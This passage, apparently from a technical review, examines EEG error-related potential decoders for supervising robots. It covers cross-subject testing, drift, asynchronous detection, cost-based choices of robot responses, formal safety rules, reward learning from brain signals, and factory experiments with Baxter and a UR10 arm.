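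Even a version of EEGNet for three electrodes has 2,017 adjustable values, about 40 for each of the trials in Baxter's first training block. Recordings from other people can provide more data, but brains, skulls and electrode positions differ, so a decoder trained on a group may fit a new user poorly. Researchers measure this with leave-one-subject-out testing. For example, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used recordings from twelve people who had watched a robot. It trained EEGNet on eleven of them, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this with each person left out in turn. The average score estimates how well the decoder would work for a new user without calibration.

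Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) ran such a test in *ERP-XTTN* under conditions close to live use, with only three electrodes and a filter that needed no future samples. They compared their network, ERP-XTTN, with EEGNet, a larger network called EEG-Deformer, and a method derived from the Baxter approach that combines xDAWN, covariance matrices and a tangent space. The table shows the average AUC for two sets of ErrPs that followed feedback and one set that followed people's own mistakes.

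| Decoder | HRI Cursor (11 people) | BNCI (6 people) | Own mistakes (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| EEG-Deformer | 0.852 | 0.787 | 0.840 |
| xDAWN and covariance | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.793 |
| ERP-XTTN | 0.837 | 0.771 | 0.824 |

The older method scored within about 0.02 of EEGNet on ErrPs that followed feedback. The gap was wider for people's own mistakes, but a robot's supervisor mostly sees mistakes they didn't make. Results varied much more between people than between decoders. On the HRI Cursor data, individual AUCs had a standard deviation of about 0.10 with every decoder.

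All these scores are well above Baxter's 0.65, although the decoders had no data from the person they were tested on. Neural networks cannot explain most of the improvement, since the older method showed it too. The amount of training data is one likely reason. A decoder for the HRI Cursor data had nearly 5,000 examples, with about 480 trials from each of ten other people. The tasks also differed, and simple feedback may be easier to judge than the first swing of a robot arm.

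Wyman and Hirshfield also averaged the EEG from the cases in the HRI Cursor data where their network falsely detected an error. The average waveform had the same sequence of peaks as a real ErrP, but the peaks were smaller. Some resemblance is inevitable, because the network picks out whatever looks like an ErrP. Some correct actions may also have surprised the participants and produced real ErrPs.

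Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested EEGNet on recordings of twelve people who had watched a real robot make errors. For most people, a decoder trained on the others reached an accuracy of 70 to 90%, but for some it barely exceeded chance. In the part of the test they call "online", the researchers streamed the recordings to the decoder as if they were live, but nobody was watching a robot at the time. Because accuracy varied so much between people, the average is a poor guide to whether the decoder will work for a new supervisor.

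### Pretraining without labels

Because labelled errors are scarce, researchers can first train a network on the many recordings without error labels. In this self-supervised pretraining, they hide parts of a recording and train the network to fill in the gaps. To do this well, the network has to learn how brain responses usually unfold and how signals at different electrodes relate. Researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task with a smaller set of labelled examples.

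In *ERP-FM*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on about 1.5 million single trials of event-related potentials from 3,696 people. These potentials are brief brain responses to particular events, and they include both the ErrP and the P300. In tests on 12 other datasets, ERP-FM had the best average rank among 18 methods, although another method did better in 16 of the 36 comparisons.

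Earlier pretrained networks for general EEG have sometimes done worse on event-related potentials than networks without pretraining. Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the length of the pieces into which a network divides the recording. Several general networks use pieces of about one second, long enough to contain a whole ErrP. Pieces of a quarter or half a second consistently worked better. The kind of EEG used for pretraining seems to matter less, because pretraining on recordings of other brain activity also helped.

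Pretraining could shorten calibration for a robot's supervisor. *SpellerSSL* (2025) pretrained a network on other people's recordings and then fine-tuned it on a new user's calibration data, working with the P300 responses that people use to pick letters on a screen. Pretraining greatly improved the network's reconstruction of the new user's signals, even when the earlier recordings came from people imagining movements, but better reconstruction does not guarantee better detection.

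Fine-tuning can change the whole network or only the last layer, which makes the final classification. According to *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (2026), 15 studies adjusted the whole network and 12 adjusted only the last layer. Whole-network adjustment performed better in seven of the eight studies that compared it with an alternative. However, it fits many more values to a small calibration set, so it can more easily fit noise.

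ERP-FM was tested on 12 datasets, none of which involved people watching a robot make errors. Six were about recognising Parkinson's disease or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the others covered tasks such as spotting rare sounds. The pretraining data did include people's responses to their own mistakes. Higher average performance would not show whether pretraining helps someone whose signals are hard to decode.

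### Drift from one session to the next

A decoder that works in the morning may do worse in the afternoon, because electrodes shift and the wearer tires, so the same reaction produces a somewhat different recording. *EEG-Driven Intention Decoding* (Alosaimi, Alsayyari and colleagues, 2026) identifies this drift as a main obstacle to decoding outside the laboratory, along with users whose brain activity shows no clear pattern.

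Common ways of testing a decoder hide drift. Alosaimi and colleagues recorded twelve people who drove a rover by remote control in ten sessions over several days. They sorted the recordings for each driving command by time, cut them into 100 pieces, and used the first 70% of each piece for training and the rest for testing. This prevents a decoder from training on later moments within a piece, but every test section still directly follows training data, so the results do not show how well a decoder would work on a new day. The offline tests with Baxter had a similar weakness, because they drew training trials from throughout the session. The live decoder had only earlier trials to train on, so drift, along with the shortage of data, may have contributed to its lower scores.

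Recalibrating the decoder at the start of each session would correct much of the drift, but it would take time. Updating the decoder during work is harder because the updates need labels showing which of the robot's actions were wrong, and the robot depends on the supervisor to identify those.

*NeuroTTT* (2025) describes how to adapt a pretrained network without labels. During fine-tuning, the network learns its main task alongside extra tasks that the computer can generate and score automatically, such as identifying a missing frequency band or putting shuffled segments back in order. When new recordings arrive, the network can continue training on these extra tasks to adapt to changes in the signal. The paper also describes training the network to make more confident classifications. This could be risky for a robot that seldom errs, because the network could become more confident by always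 outputting "no error". The method was not designed specifically for ErrPs, and drift remains a general problem. The review *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* (Yu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent EEG and differences between recording devices among the field's unsolved difficulties.

### Robots that keep moving

The decoders described so far are time-locked. They analyse a window that starts at a known event, which Baxter's switch supplied. When an arm curves gradually towards the wrong bin, no such event marks the error, and a person may notice it early in one trial and late in the next. In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), a robot named a tool aloud, then moved its arm and pointed at a tool. A mismatch was certain only once the robot pointed, but people could guess it from the direction of the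 arm. The researchers therefore extracted features from windows that slid both forwards and backwards in time.

Continuous tasks seem to make ErrPs harder to decode even when the moment of the error is known. *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* reports time-locked accuracies of about 65% for errors in carrying out the user's commands and 75% for failures to reach the goal. The decoding method was probably not the cause, because it was an established one that had scored higher in tasks with separate steps. Without a starting time, the decoder worked much better using the strength of brain rhythms, which depends less on exact timing, than using the shape of the waveform.

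One way round the problem is to give the robot's plans a visible onset. For the doctoral thesis *Error-related potentials-based human-robot intelligent system* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), Wang mounted a screen on a small wheeled robot that drove towards a T-junction. Every 1.5 to 2 seconds, the screen flashed a left or right arrow, and participants judged whether it matched the destination they had been given. In offline tests on 13 people, a decoder classified responses to single flashes before the junction with 68.3% accuracy. For the robot's actual turn, accuracy was 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wang suspects that the recordings were not precisely aligned with the turn. The decoder also had only one example of a turn for every six flashes before the junction.

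A majority vote over the last three flashes before the junction raised the accuracy to 77.57%, the figure given in the thesis's summary. Using all six flashes gave only 72.3%, and Wang chose the last three after comparing the results, so the higher figure is probably somewhat optimistic. In live sessions with four people, the same vote was right 69.0% of the time. The robot moved continuously, but the detection was still time-locked to the flashes. The arrows also pointed each way three times in random order, so they did not show the robot's real plan. If the robot showed its true intention, the supervisor could object before it turned, but she would have to keep watching a screen.

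Asynchronous detection needs no marked event, because the decoder checks the EEG continuously. Three years before Wang's thesis, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, reported what they believed to be the first live demonstration. Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target by moving their own hand, which they could not see. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped responding at an unexpected moment and rose five centimetres. When the decoder detected an ErrP, the arm came back down and the person regained control.

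The team trained a decoder for each person on 240 trials, using a 450-millisecond window that began 300 milliseconds after each error. During live use, the decoder analysed a new window every 18 milliseconds and reported an error only if two windows in a row passed a threshold chosen for that person, so a single noisy window could not trigger a detection. Because the window ended 750 milliseconds after the error, the decoder took about as long to react as Baxter's decoder did.

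The detector caught errors in 70% of the trials that contained one and made no detections in 86.8% of the trials that did not. The first figure is a little generous, because a detection at any time after the error counted, even a late one that could have been a coincidence. The second is less favourable than it looks, because correct trials lasted only about two seconds. A false detection occurred in 13.2% of them, and at that rate there would be about four a minute. Lopes-Dias and colleagues let the arm carry on after false detections to keep the experiment running smoothly, so it is unknown how people would have responded to an arm that kept stopping for no reason.

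Later work from the same line of research has tried to reduce calibration. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) tested a generic classifier, which is not fitted to each user, on people with spinal cord injury. *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* kept individual training but used only 22 error trials and 50 correct ones per person. The researchers chose each person's time window from the average response. These windows began on average 450 milliseconds after the error, 150 milliseconds later than the fixed window in the 2019 experiment.

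The errors in the 2019 study were also abrupt. The decoder received no start times for them, but participants saw the arm halt and lift, which probably made their responses sharp and consistent. Participants were steering the arm too, which tends to strengthen ErrPs. Neither condition applies when a supervisor gradually realises that an autonomous arm is heading for the wrong bracket.

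## What should the robot do when a signal is detected?

When a decoder detects an error-related potential (ErrP), the robot's controller has to choose a response even though the detection may be false. The robot can slow down, which is the mildest response, or it can pause and ask, stop, switch to another option or return control to the person. Changing what the robot has learned has the most lasting effect. The controller should require more evidence for responses that would do more harm after a false detection.

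A short calculation shows how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that the robot really made a mistake, given the decoder's output. B is the harm that a response prevents if there was a mistake, and C is the harm it causes if there was none. On average, the response does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (B + C)

For example, with the earlier decoder (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), p is about 30% after a detection when 5% of the robot's actions are wrong. Suppose a mistake does 10 units of harm and any response prevents it completely. If slowing down needlessly does 1 unit of harm, p has to exceed 9%, so the arm should slow down. If a needless abrupt stop does 10 units of harm because it might drop the load, p has to exceed 50%, so the arm should not stop abruptly on this evidence alone.

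The controller also has evidence from the robot's other sensors, such as a camera that checks which bracket the arm is reaching for. Adding EEG to this evidence can make individual judgements worse even if it improves them on average. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) measures this effect as "system gain", the prediction loss without EEG minus the loss with it. Suppose the estimated chance of an error is 20% from the camera alone and 60% with EEG added. With squared error as the loss, the gain is 0.48 if the robot was wrong (0.64 − 0.16) and −0.32 if it was right (0.04 − 0.36). Nobody knows at the time whether the robot is wrong, so a working system would have to predict the gain from earlier cases before deciding whether to use the EEG.

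### What each response can cost

| Response | Cost of a false detection | When the response is itself dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A little lost time | The task depends on speed, as when a slow welding torch overheats the metal |
| Pause and ask | An interruption, and a question to answer | The supervisor is already overloaded, or the arm waits in an unstable position |
| Stop | Lost time, a restart and perhaps a spoiled part | The arm is holding a load, pressing on something or blocking someone's way out |
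| Switch to the other option | A correct action becomes a wrong one | The new movement crosses a space that a person is reaching into |
| Return control | The supervisor gets work she did not expect | She is not ready, or her hands are not on the controls |
| Change what the robot has learned | A correct action becomes less likely in future | The change weakens a safe habit and nobody notices until later |

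Slowing down is easy to reverse and gives the decoder time to collect more EEG data. A controller could therefore slow the arm after a weak signal and stop it only if later EEG data confirm the detection.

When a detection is uncertain, the robot can pause and ask the supervisor to resolve it. In a mock drilling task, the supervisor answered with a hand gesture. But with the example decoder, most of the questions would be unnecessary.

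Whether stopping is the safest response depends on what the arm is doing. An arm that brakes hard while carrying a heavy part can swing or drop it. Cutting the power may make a vacuum gripper release the part, but leaving the power on may let the arm keep pressing on a trapped hand. The designer therefore has to define a safe way to stop for each stage of the task. When the arm is holding a load in the air, this might mean lowering the load to the nearest surface first.

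Returning control to the supervisor is risky because people who have been monitoring for a long time are often unprepared to take over. The arm could hold still until the supervisor takes the controls and confirms, but this has the same dangers as stopping.

### When switching makes things worse

In the experiments by Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, Baxter responded to a detected error by switching to its other target. With the example decoder and 1,000 actions, switching would correct 40 of the 50 mistakes but turn 95 correct actions into mistakes. The number of mistakes would rise from 50 to 105, so the robot would do better to ignore the decoder.

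At Baxter's error rate of 30%, the same decoder would correct 240 of 300 mistakes but turn 70 correct actions into mistakes, leaving 130 in total. Switching reduces mistakes only when more than about 11% of the robot's actions are wrong. It can therefore look useful in a laboratory test with a robot that errs often, even though it would add mistakes to the work of a reliable one.

*When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) makes the same point about a system that used electrodes inside the skull. Paul Weger and colleagues recorded ten people with epilepsy, who already had the electrodes for medical reasons, as they played a racing game by making grasping movements. An error detector reversed unwanted lane changes, and two participants played with this correction running live. A lane change is easy to undo, and a robot can likewise put a bracket back in its bin. But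 it cannot undo a hole drilled in the wrong place, so the signal would have to arrive before the drill touched the metal.

### Planning a new route

A mobile robot can treat an ErrP as evidence of an obstacle that its sensors missed. Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated wheelchair robot in *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals*. Such robots can fail to detect holes in the floor, slippery surfaces and small objects. When the system detects an ErrP, it estimates where the obstacle is, adds it to the robot's map and plans a new path.

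Omer and colleagues recorded brain signals from ten people and compared ErrPs with an active method, in which participants steered by looking at squares that flickered at different rates. The decoder was right 72.9% of the time with ErrPs and 84.9% with the flickering squares, yet participants completed the task more often with ErrPs. One participant succeeded 71% of the time with ErrPs and 43% with the squares. The researchers explain that the robot could avoid the obstacle by itself after one correct ErrP detection, while steering required several correct commands. If each command independently has an 84.9% chance of being right, two in a row are both right only 72% of the time.

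The ErrP method also took less mental effort, but participants were less engaged, which is a drawback because the method depends on the person noticing the obstacle.

Participants watched videos of about four seconds, and the robot hit an obstacle in 20% of them. An arrow showed beforehand which way the robot should turn, so participants had little to judge for themselves. They also pressed a key during the trials, and the researchers used these presses to time the EEG, so hand movements may have affected what the decoder learned. Achanccaray and colleagues report 78.6% accuracy for an earlier study of the same approach, also with a virtual wheelchair.

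A false detection puts an obstacle on the map where there is none. In a wide room the robot takes a short detour, but in a corridor the planner may find no path. Obstacles added because of a brain signal should expire unless the robot's sensors or further signals confirm them. A sudden turn could also be dangerous, particularly if the robot is a wheelchair carrying a passenger.

### Limits set by formal rules

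In shared control, both the person and the robot's program influence its movements. Formal rules can restrict those movements whatever the person or the decoder does. Oklahoma State University's March 2026 announcement, *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making*, describes a project led by Hemanth Manjunatha that combines such rules with ErrP detection for remotely operated robots. After detecting an ErrP, the system can slow down, stop or return control to the operator.

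The project writes its rules in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for stating how measured quantities, such as speed or distance, must behave over time. An STL rule is built from comparisons that are true or false at each moment, such as "the speed is at most 0.1 metres per second". It combines them using logical connectives, such as "and", "not" and "if … then", and time operators. G ("globally") requires a condition to hold at every moment in an interval, and F ("finally") requires it to hold at at least one moment.

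Here is an example of a rule in words. Throughout a 60-second task, whenever the decoder's error score reaches its threshold, the arm must slow to 0.1 metres per second or less within half a second and stay that slow for two seconds. In symbols:

G[0,T] ( s ≥ θ → F[0,a] G[0,b] ( v ≤ v₀ ) )

Here s is the decoder's score, θ is the threshold and v is the arm's speed. The task length T is 60 seconds, a is 0.5 seconds, b is 2 seconds and v₀ is 0.1 metres per second. The arrow means "if … then". The intervals inside the brackets start at detection, except the last, which starts once the arm has slowed.

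STL also gives the margin by which a movement satisfies or breaks a rule. If the arm's speed peaks at 0.07 metres per second during the two slow seconds, the margin is 0.03, and if it peaks at 0.15, the margin is −0.05. A controller can calculate the margin for each candidate movement and reject any with a negative margin.

The half-second rule can conflict with other rules. Suppose another rule limits braking to 1 metre per second squared while the arm carries a load. An arm moving at 1 metre per second would then need 0.9 seconds to slow to 0.1 metres per second, which is too long. To satisfy both rules, the arm must never carry a load faster than 0.6 metres per second. Writing the rules formally exposes this conflict before the robot moves.

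The example rule applies only after a detection. If the decoder misses a mistake, the score stays below the threshold and the arm can continue the mistake without breaking the rule. The robot therefore also needs rules that don't depend on EEG, such as a minimum distance from people. Even then, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot's sensors and of the model of its movements.

Oklahoma State University reports that the team has created a decoder that learns general patterns from many people and then adapts to each user. It also describes simulations of robot interactions and a real-time connection to physical hardware. The announcement contains no detection rates or test results and cites no paper. The team aims to use the system in nuclear decommissioning and deep-sea inspection, and to release its data, models and code publicly. The university claims that the robot can respond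 "in milliseconds", but this can only refer to the step after detection, since earlier decoders first needed most of a second of EEG.

### Learning from error signals

An ErrP can also change how a robot behaves next time. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for each, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimated value. The designer can make a detected ErrP a penalty of −1 and the absence of one a reward of +1. After each attempt, the robot updates its estimate:

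New value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.2, the estimate starts at 0, and the robot takes the correct bracket five times. The table shows what happens if the decoder is right every time and if it falsely detects an ErrP on the third attempt.

| Attempt | Value with correct labels | Value with the third label wrong |
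|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

One false detection lowers the estimate by more than the second correct label raised it, and it takes two more correct labels to recover. If the robot's estimate for the wrong bracket was 0.15 after the third attempt, that bracket would now have the higher estimate.

A decoder that is too inaccurate to stop a robot reliably can still help train one, because random decoding mistakes matter less over many attempts. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the correct action receives an average reward of 0.8 and the wrong one −0.6. If both rates were only 60%, the average rewards would be 0.2 and −0.2, and the robot would still learn to prefer the correct action, but more slowly.

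Mistakes that repeatedly affect the same action do not average out. If a correct but surprising movement produces an ErrP 60% of the time, it earns an average reward of −0.2, and the robot learns to avoid it. An inattentive supervisor causes the opposite problem, because her lack of response rewards whatever the robot does. Giving no reward when there is no ErrP could reduce this risk.

In a series of studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review, people controlled a robot arm with hand gestures that had no fixed meaning. The robot responded to each gesture with an action, and an ErrP counted against that pairing if the person had wanted a different action. Later studies added new gestures during the session, so the robot had to keep adapting. The decoder's accuracy reached about 87%, and the robot's learning correlated closely with the decoder's performance (0.87 to 0.97), as expected,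 since the decoder supplied the reward.

In other studies in the review, robots learned using decoders of differing accuracy. In one, people guessed from a humanoid robot's gaze which of three objects it had chosen. Both the person and the robot adapted after wrong guesses, which the decoder recognised with 81.8% accuracy. Correct guesses rose from chance (33%) to 70–90% within 10 to 40 trials. In another study, a robot arm learned a route to a target in about nine iterations, although the decoder was only about 60% accurate. However, the route lay along a single line, so the arm had little to learn.

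Harder tasks need far more attempts than a person could watch. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs the person only at the beginning. It first trains a network to predict the person's judgements from a limited number of ErrPs. The network's predictions guide the robot's early exploration, and the robot then learns from a reward for reaching the goal. The task was to move a block around a wall in simulation.

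Vukelić and colleagues had three people train the network with their brain signals, while three others pressed one key for a correct movement and another for a wrong one. They report that the brain signals sped up learning and worked about as well as the key presses. Three people per group are too few to show that the methods are equivalent. The comparison is still useful because a key press is simple and needs no decoder, so brain signals would have to offer some other advantage, such as leaving the hands free.

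Kim and colleagues used the decoder's probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Their reward was 1 minus the estimated probability of an ErrP, so it fell towards zero when an error was likely but never became negative. A simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The arm also received rewards and penalties for events such as completing the task or hitting an obstacle.

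Kim and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the arm. In tests late in training, the arm completed the task 0% of the time with a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions. It succeeded 54% of the time with a dense reward, which also scored how closely it followed an ideal path, and 39% with decoded EEG. Results varied so much between runs that it is hard to tell whether the dense reward worked better than EEG. The EEG-trained arm's paths were no more direct than those of the arm with the sparse reward, though Kim and colleagues say the aim was to follow people's preferences, not to find the shortest route.

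The 12 people had watched a different robot, so their recorded EEG contained no judgements of the simulated arm. The software must have used some other rule to match recordings to movements. The experiment therefore tests how well learning tolerates a noisy decoder, but not whether a watching person could teach the arm something its designers had left out. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

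The Russian news article *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека* (2026) describes Neural Value Alignment, a system with which researchers at KAIST in South Korea and Microsoft Research Asia tried to get more than a yes-or-no label from EEG. If someone asks for water and the robot brings coffee, it has the wrong goal. If it goes to the kitchen tap when there is a bottle on the table, it has the right goal but the wrong method. The researchers found different EEG patterns for the two kinds of error and trained a network to distinguish them. A robot could then change its goal in the first case and only its method in the second. They have demonstrated the system only in simulations, and the article gives no accuracy figures.

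### Recording brain reactions as training data

Companies are also starting to collect brain reactions before any robot uses them. Encord, which makes tools for AI training data, is running a trial with the German company Zander Labs at a warehouse in San Leandro, California. *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) describes a worker pulling blocks from a Jenga tower while wearing a headset with a camera and EEG sensors. Zander Labs tries to detect states such as surprise, intention and error recognition, which can then serve as labels for the video.

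The labels might mark the moment when a movement began to go wrong. PCWPlus' *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat* gives the example of a tower that starts to tilt, which the player may notice well before it falls. Signs of concentration could also show which parts of a task are difficult, so a robot could use a larger, slower model for those parts and a faster one elsewhere.

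Encord plans to test the recordings on its customers' robot models and collect many more only if the robots perform better. As PCWPlus points out, nobody has yet shown that the brain signals make training more effective.

In this work, unlike in supervision, the worker does the task herself. Her own mistakes should produce clearer signals than a robot's would, but her hand and head movements also disturb the EEG. False labels do less immediate harm because no robot reacts to them, and people can check the video before using it for training. But any false labels that they miss could affect every robot trained on the data.

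*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes the more ambitious step of training large AI models directly on human brain data, including signals of how much a person values an action or how confident they are in a rule. Robot researchers have so far mostly used simpler reward and error signals from EEG. Some of the richer signals come from deep brain regions such as the ventral striatum, so a scalp cap may not be able to record them.

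### Adapting to the supervisor's workload

Adaptive automation can use a workload estimate from EEG to change how much work the person has to do. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) explains that a system can instead respond to events that usually increase workload, such as heavy traffic, or to a decline in the person's performance.

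Aricò and colleagues tested an EEG trigger on twelve student air traffic controllers in Toulouse who were finishing three years of training. The students used a realistic simulator while nine electrodes recorded their brain activity. The system measured theta power over the front of the head and alpha power over the back. It learned each student's pattern from two three-minute practice scenarios, one easy and one hard, and distinguished the two with 75% average accuracy.

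The system produced a new estimate every eighth of a second but averaged the estimates over 30 seconds to prevent the display from changing too often. When the average passed the student's personal threshold, the simulator changed the display in four ways:

- It showed only critical alarms.
- It highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio.
- It replaced the blinking collision warning with a shrinking box that was easier to notice.
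- It hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector.

Each student completed two 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with the adaptive display and one without. Each scenario began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones, and the researchers excluded the middle five minutes from the analysis. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

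| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Display changes in hard and easy periods | More in hard periods | 0.04 |
| EEG workload in hard periods | Lower with the adaptive display | 0.04 |
| Reaction times, adjusted for number of aircraft | Faster with the adaptive display | 0.045 |
| Workload as rated by the students | No significant difference | 0.068 |

The display therefore changed mostly when the work was hard, and the students worked faster with it. The ratings covered the whole scenario, including the easy part, which may have hidden a real benefit. But all three significant results were close to the usual 0.05 cut-off, and with twelve students and several comparisons, one or more could be due to chance.

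The experiment also compared the adaptive display with no assistance. The students might have done equally well if the display had changed whenever traffic was heavy, or if the helpful changes had been on throughout. The reduction in EEG workload is also hard to interpret because the display hid aircraft and alarms, and visual changes can themselves affect alpha power. Faster reactions are better evidence of a benefit, but they do not show that the brain signal was necessary.

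A robot's controller could respond to high workload by holding back routine messages or leaving more time between actions. If the workload estimate were wrong, the supervisor would miss some information or the robot would work more slowly than necessary. Holding back messages becomes dangerous if the system treats the first sign of a fault as a routine message. The 30-second average also delays the response. If workload rose suddenly and the threshold were halfway between the old and new levels, the average would take about 15 seconds to reach it, and a robot arm could finish several movements in that time.

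## What has been shown on manufacturing tasks?

Researchers have tested error signals on simulated factory tasks, mostly with robots programmed to make mistakes. In one test, seven untrained people supervised Baxter, the robot from the 2017 experiment, as it moved a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2018) report in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* that Baxter's first choice was right in 69.5% of trials, and the drill ended up at the right target in 97.3%. An EEG decoder could pause the robot and muscle signals from the forearm could redirect it, so either might have produced the gain.

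### Pausing with EEG, correcting with the wrist

A light marked the correct target at the start of each trial. Baxter picked a target at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and made a first movement towards it. As in 2017, a switch under the arm started an 800-millisecond EEG recording. If the decoder detected an error-related potential (ErrP), Baxter stopped and lit up its current choice. The person flexed the right wrist to move the selection one target left, or extended it to move one target right. After 3.5 seconds without another gesture, the robot accepted the selection and continued. If the decoder detected no ErrP, the arm kept going, but the person could interrupt it with a gesture at any time.

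Electromyography (EMG) measures the voltages that muscles produce, which are much larger than those from the brain. The system used two pairs of electrodes, one pair on the inner forearm and one on the outer. Eighty times a second, a small neural network labelled the latest 1.2 seconds of muscle activity as a left gesture, a right gesture or neither. The system accepted a gesture only if at least 60% of the last 12 labels matched it.

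One wrist movement could easily count as two, because the opposing muscles pull the hand back afterwards. To prevent this, the team added time-shifted copies of each gesture to the training data. They kept the gesture's label on copies shifted by up to 0.1 seconds and labeled copies shifted by 0.4 to 0.5 seconds as "no gesture". This taught the network to respond only when a gesture was near the middle of its window.

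The researchers called the system "plug-and-play" because they trained both decoders entirely on data from other people. In a warm-up with cued gestures, the muscle decoder detected a single, correct gesture in 92.8% of 345 trials. It did less well during supervision, when it recognised 221 of 336 left gestures (65.8%) and 202 of 237 right gestures (85.2%). Most of the gestures it missed came in quick succession, and the person could repeat them. It detected a gesture when nobody had made one only 17 times in about five hours.

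### How much did the EEG contribute?

In their review, Achanccaray and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 54% for the EEG decoder. A coin toss would score 50%, and a decoder that never reported an error would score 69.5%. They also say that two people tested the EEG decoder and three tested the muscle decoder. In the original results, however, the EEG scores cover all seven people, and the gesture scores cover six because nobody filmed the first session. The review's smaller numbers probably refer to the people whose recordings trained the decoders.

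DelPreto and colleagues chart the EEG scores and describe them as fairly consistent between people and fairly balanced between right and wrong choices. It is therefore reasonable to assume that sensitivity and specificity were both about 54%. Applying these rates to the 1,054 trials in the chart gives the following estimate.

| | Decoder stops the robot | Decoder lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot wrong (321)** | 173 | 148 |
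| **Robot right (733)** | 337 | 396 |

Baxter would have stopped 510 times, and about 34% of those stops would have followed a real mistake. Random stops would have followed one 30.5% of the time, so a stop gave almost no information about whether the robot was wrong.

By the same estimate, the decoder would have missed about 148 mistakes. Only about 28 trials ended at the wrong target, so people must have corrected at least 120 of the missed mistakes with an unprompted gesture. Gestures alone would probably have brought the final score close to 97%, although the experiment had no gesture-only condition to confirm this. Achanccaray and colleagues attribute the near-perfect result to two error detectors working in parallel, but these numbers suggest that the second detector, a person watching the robot and moving her wrist, hardly needed the decoder.

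The EEG also did not save time overall. Trials in which the decoder stopped the robot and the person then gestured took 8.2 seconds longer than uninterrupted ones, compared with 5.6 seconds longer when people interrupted the robot themselves. This comparison is rough because the two groups of trials may have needed different numbers of gestures. It also leaves out false stops that required no gesture, and it does not show which method halted the arm sooner. The EEG recording was complete 0.8 seconds after the arm began to move, while the system took about 1.1 seconds to recognise a gesture after the hand began to move. A faster halt could matter if the drill were about to touch metal, but only if the decoder were usually right.

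The EEG decoder was trained on only three sessions, all with other people, and each trial supplied 1,386 numbers. The researchers kept the decoder unchanged throughout, partly so that the muscle system would have faulty EEG decisions to correct. On stored recordings, the decoder's two neural networks had AUCs of about 0.70. If their outputs for right and wrong choices follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 65% at a balanced threshold. Live accuracy was about ten points lower.

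### Crushed parts, dropped parts and sudden movements

Assembly workers often have both hands on the part, so they can't make a wrist gesture. *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration* (Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues, 2021) therefore investigated EEG as a hands-free emergency stop. The researchers recorded 21 people with a mobile headset during ten assembly tasks with a UR10, an industrial robot arm designed to work near people. In staged emergencies, the arm dropped the workpiece, crushed it on the worktable, or moved unexpectedly to simulate a malfunction.

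The headset had 14 channels. The researchers described each stretch of EEG using a continuous wavelet transform, which compares the signal with a short wave stretched to many lengths to show when fast and slow fluctuations occur. They counted the peaks in the result and passed the counts to a decision tree, which produces its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a count exceeds a certain number.

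Buerkle and colleagues report high accuracy and strong similarities between the brain's responses to the three emergencies. The similarity is useful because a factory cannot stage every fault to train a decoder. If a dropped part and a sudden movement produce much the same response, the decoder might also recognise a fault it has never encountered. A stricter test would train the decoder on two kinds of emergency and test it on the third.

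The analysis took place offline, so no brain signal ever stopped the robot. Achanccaray and colleagues report that the best time window was 250 milliseconds. In other experiments, the main peaks came about 300 and 400 milliseconds after a robot moved the wrong way, so a window that opened at the start of the emergency would close before those peaks. The decoder may have used a later window or relied on something other than the usual ErrP. The noise of a part hitting the table can startle a person, who then blinks and tenses her face and neck, which also changes the voltage at the scalp. A startle response could be useful for triggering an emergency stop, but a decoder that relied on it would miss quiet mistakes, such as the robot reaching for the wrong bracket.

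A short window also means the decoder makes more decisions, each of which could be wrong. Four windows a second over an eight-hour shift add up to 115,200 decisions. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, the decoder would stop the robot needlessly about 115 times. The controller could wait for several detections in a row, but this would lose some of the time a short window saves.

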